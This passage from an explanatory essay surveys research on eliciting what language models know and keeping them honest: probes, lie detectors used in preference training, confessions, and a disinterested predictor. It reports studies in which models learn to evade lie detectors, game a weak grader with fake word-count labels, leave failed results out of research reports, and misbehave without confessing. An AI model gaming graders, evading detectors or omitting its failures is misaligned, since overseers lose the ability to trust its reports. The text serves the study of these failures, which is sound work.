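But many other features are just as consistent as truth. If the prompt mentions a character who has an opinion on every question, assigning a probability of 1 to the answer the character would give and 0 to the other makes the loss exactly zero, even if the character is always wrong. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that arbitrary features can satisfy the condition, and showed that in practice the method tends to find the most prominent one. What most people believe could also be such a feature, so the human simulator problem could return even without human labels. In *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito,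 Maiya and colleagues (2024) tried to reduce the problem by grouping similar examples and adjusting each group separately.

### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

A consistent pattern might still be the truth, and researchers can test this with a model whose errors they control. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained 96 small models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained the name Bob. For example, when Bob's name appeared with an addition problem, a model accepted a sum if its first digit was one too high.

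The researchers then trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. They scored each probe by how often it would rank a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5. A probe that followed Bob's errors would score 0.53, and one that captured everything Alice "knew" would score 0.87. The best probe scored 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap between those two scores. When it didn't have to generalize from easy to hard questions, it recovered 89%.

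This is good evidence that a model can represent the truth while outputting something else. The method of Burns and colleagues did less well, recovering 54% of the gap when it used only Alice's easy questions and 15% when it used all the questions, as it was designed to. Its main attraction is that it can learn from questions nobody has answered, but here those questions made it worse. On one model, writing the questions in a variety of styles reduced the recovery from 67% to zero.

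Mallen and colleagues also tried using the probes only to raise an alarm. They recorded the typical probe scores on Alice's easy questions and flagged any question whose scores were unusual. The best versions distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with a detection score of 0.95. An alarm gives someone a reason to abstain, though it doesn't provide the right answer.

The probes had an easier task than they would with a dangerous model. The researchers had created each model's errors with light extra training and tied them to a single word. They also knew where in the network to look, which matters because probes worked best in the middle layers, while those that read later layers sometimes just repeated the false output.

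### Three obstacles for elicitation

Real tasks differ from most of these test sets in ways that could matter. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets to show how much these differences matter. They used two versions of the open model Llama 3.1 to test methods that use no labels and methods that learn from easy labelled questions.

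| Obstacle | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Something stands out more than truth | Choose the correct solution to a maths problem when the prompt says a character agrees with one of them | Most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy |
| Nearly all the examples are alike | Tell malicious computer commands from safe ones after seeing 99% or 100% safe examples | No method that used those examples scored above 0.75 |
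| Some questions have no answer the model could know | Score maths solutions mixed with political value judgements | Every method was about as confident about the politics as about the maths |

The drop in the first test depended on how prominent the distraction was. Extra punctuation lowered most methods' scores by less than 5 points, and a change of tense lowered them by less than 2. In a similar test with statements from a political fact-checking website, the researchers asked which statements were accurate, but nearly every method sorted them by political leaning.

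Training on easy questions avoided the second obstacle, because it never used the lopsided examples. In the larger Llama model, a probe trained only on whether one number is larger than another scored 0.87 at spotting malicious commands. This was surprisingly good generalization from easy questions to hard ones, but the same training scored only 0.67 in the smaller model.

In the third test, Canavan and colleagues measured how much of the variation in the scores came from the maths. If a method were equally confident about both, the figure would be 50%. It was below 60% for every method, even though some ranked the maths solutions well. A chemist could not use this confidence to decide when to abstain.

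They also tried combining many probes, and combining unlabelled data with easy labelled questions. Both sometimes helped, but neither was reliable. Some of the datasets were artificial, and the tests didn't include models that deliberately interfere. In real use, without an answer key, people couldn't tell a method that had found political leaning from one that had found the truth.

Even if all of this worked, it would expose the model that sells coughing lessons but not the one that sincerely believes the misconception.

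### Sending suspect answers to careful reviewers

Developers can also use a probe to improve the ratings that a model trains on. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) proposes a method for this called SOLiD. Developers train a lie detector on the model's internal activity, using a small set of answers they know to be truthful or deceptive. When they collect ratings, the detector scores every answer. Suspect answers go to a careful, expensive reviewer, and the rest go to a cheap reviewer who is easily fooled. Training then continues as in RLHF.

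As the title warns, the model might learn to evade the detector instead of becoming honest. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, tested how this depends on the size of the model. They simulated the reviewers, giving an undetected lie a value of 2, a truthful answer 1, and a detected lie −1. If the truthful answer has value *R*<sub>t</sub> and the lie has value *R*<sub>d</sub>, the reviewers prefer the truth with probability

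$$\frac{e^{R_t}}{e^{R_t} + e^{R_d}}$$

A lie beats the truth 73% of the time if it goes undetected, but only 12% of the time if it is detected. Telling the truth is a better strategy than lying as long as the model can't predict which lies will be detected.

When the detector was set to catch 99% of lies, undetected lies made up 34% of the answers from the smallest Llama model, which has one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and 14% of those from the largest, which has 405 billion. This drop was not certain in advance, because larger models are easier for a detector to read but also better at learning what a reviewer misses.

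The 14% is less reassuring than the trend. The detector caught 99% of the lies in the training data. If it had worked as well on the trained model, at most 1% of the answers could have been undetected lies, even if every answer had been a lie. Either training favoured the lies that the detector misses, or the detector was much worse at catching lies in the model's own writing.

Changing the data caused more trouble. With the detector set to catch 90% of lies, Hollinsworth and colleagues counted how many honest answers it wrongly flagged:

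| Model | Detector trained on the same kind of data | Detector trained on other data |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.3% | 3.7% to 14% |
| Qwen | 1.9% | 43% to 67% |

The careful reviewers would have to read 190 of every 10,000 honest answers from Qwen in the first case and between 4,300 and 6,700 in the second, where the method saves little money. A cheaper version rejects every flagged answer without a review. It worked about as well when false alarms were rare, but it would penalize honesty if most honest answers were flagged.

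The method also assumes that people can detect a lie if they put in enough effort. FAR.AI, which ran these experiments, acknowledges this assumption in *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors*, but treats the difficulty as one of expense, since closely reviewing one long transcript could cost thousands of dollars. In the experiments, anyone who read the conversation could spot the lie, because the prompt contained the facts. For the chemist's molecule, even an unlimited budget wouldn't help a reviewer who doesn't know the answer. Developers would have to train the detector on questions people can check and use it on questions they can't, and that kind of change went badly in these experiments.

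Researchers at Anthropic point out another gap in lie detectors, which score only assertions. A model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false, as the AI agents did when they left failed results out of their research reports.

### Confessions

Training could also give a model an incentive to report its own misconduct. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers, it is asked for a report on what the answer should have achieved, whether it did, and where the model was unsure. Training rewards this *confession* only for honesty, and an admission never reduces the reward for the original answer.

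Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that when a model has fooled one grader, confessing to a second is usually easier than fooling it too. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so the trick earns more. Suppose a false confession would also fool its grader 50% of the time. An honest confession can show how the trick worked, so the grader may accept it 90% of the time. Honesty can therefore earn more even if the confession grader is easy to fool, as long as it accepts honest confessions more often than false ones.

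An experiment with a weak grader supports this. The model's task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The grader was bad at counting, so the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after a sentence regardless of its length. As training went on, the grader got worse at noticing failures in the letters. The same grader judged the model's confessions, which became more accurate until the model admitted nearly every failure.

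In OpenAI's tests, the model misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of cases on average. That is a percentage of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so the share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed must be higher. For example, if the model misbehaved in half of all cases, it did not confess to about 9% of its misbehaviour.

OpenAI found that most failures to confess came from real confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't detected its mistake. This is reassuring about deception, but it also means that confessions work worst for honest mistakes. Barak and colleagues add that a model might confess truthfully to what people ask about and omit what nobody thought to ask.

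When nobody can check an answer, a model's admission of a fault would be very useful, because a fault is easy to verify once the model points to it. For example, a model could report that it had guessed how the liver breaks down a molecule, and the chemist could look at that step. A report that everything was fine would be much less useful, because the absence of faults is as hard to verify as the answer itself. The tests on OpenAI's o3 also suggest that a model may be honest only because it believes its grader rewards honesty.

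### A predictor with no stake in the answer

Yoshua Bengio wants to remove a model's motive to please a grader. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that would only estimate how likely statements are to be true. Training would never reward it for the effects of its answers, including whether people like them.

An ordinary language model trained on the sentence "coughing can stop a heart attack" learns to produce such sentences. In Bengio's design, software would first convert that text into a record that a certain website made the claim on a certain date. It would enter only direct measurements, proofs and the results of computer programs as plain facts. Whether coughing works would be a hidden variable that the model has to estimate to explain the records. If thousands of websites copied the claim from one email,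 the email would explain all of them, so the repetition would add almost no evidence that the claim is true. People could then ask the model whether coughing works instead of asking what somebody would say about it.

The model is trained to estimate the *Bayesian posterior*, the probability that follows from the evidence and the model's starting assumptions. For harder questions, another component proposes intermediate statements, and the model estimates the probability of each. People can read these statements as an explanation. A guardrail withholds any answer that the model predicts would cause too much harm.

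Bengio and colleagues also prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, one whose answers would lead to a serious harm even behind the guardrail:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R$$

To find *R*, group all possible predictors by how well they fit the training objective, and take the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. *C* is the most by which training could increase that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. These numbers are only an illustration. The argument needs four assumptions:

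1. Dangerous predictors are rare in every group. The reason given is that a serious harm would take many false answers that all fit together.
2. Training doesn't happen to favour them, so *C* is small.
3. Nobody uses consequences as a signal, even indirectly, such as by keeping whichever version did best after its release.
4. Nobody has rigged the data or the starting assumptions.

The paper gives a theoretical case without experiments. It sets requirements for the software that labels claims and facts, but doesn't provide it. The argument also assumes that the model can apply the language of plain fact to subjects where almost everything it has read is somebody's claim. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption still needs testing.

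Bengio and colleagues say that their design only partly solves the problem of latent knowledge, because a model might hold beliefs that it can't put into words. Friedl and colleagues go further, saying that their impossibility result covers systems like this one. But that result assumes that training favors neither an honest model nor one that imitates its evaluator, and Bengio's design is meant to make training favor the honest one. The honest model should fit the data better if the truth explains the data better than human opinion does, which is most plausible where there are plenty of measurements.

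The safety proof does not cover harm from honest mistakes, such as those caused by too little data. These mistakes matter as much as deception for Bowman's goal. Bengio's model is supposed to be calibrated, so it should give a probability close to its starting one when the evidence can't settle a question. That would make it useful for deciding when to abstain as well as what to answer.

### Which methods could check one another?

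Mallen and colleagues note that a probe can be useful even if it is no more accurate than the model's own answers, as long as it makes different mistakes. A probe that repeated the model's mistakes would add nothing, like a follower who agrees with Goldman's guru.

Confessions and lie detectors are promising to combine, because confessions depend on what the model writes and detectors on its internal activity. When a model reports that it followed its instructions, a detector could test that report. FAR.AI's *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* also proposes asking whether the model answered as the user would expect, filling in "yes" on its behalf, and testing whether that "yes" is a lie. This could expose omissions, which an ordinary detector misses because the model hasn't asserted anything. It isn't yet clear whether detectors work on words the model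 didn't write. Developers would also have to keep the detector's score out of the confession's reward, or they would be training the model to beat the detector.

Probes could check debates in a similar way. A judge may fall for persuasive writing, while a probe may detect popular opinion rather than truth, and there is no obvious reason for both errors to occur on the same question. If the judge accepts an answer but the probe indicates that the model doesn't represent it as true, the answer should get a more careful review or remain unresolved. The alarm that Mallen and colleagues built could flag the answers worth debating.

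Random checks of small claims could show when a lie detector has stopped working. A developer who moves the detector to a new subject could test it on a few hundred answers from that subject that can be checked reliably. If it flags half of the correct answers, it isn't ready to be used on answers that nobody can check.

A probe, a lie detector and a confession all depend on the same model's beliefs, so none of them would catch an honest mistake. For example, if the model believes that a protein causes a disease when it is only a by-product of the disease, catching the error requires a check from outside the model, such as a debater with different training data, a predictor that has taken the original measurements into account, or an experiment on the protein.
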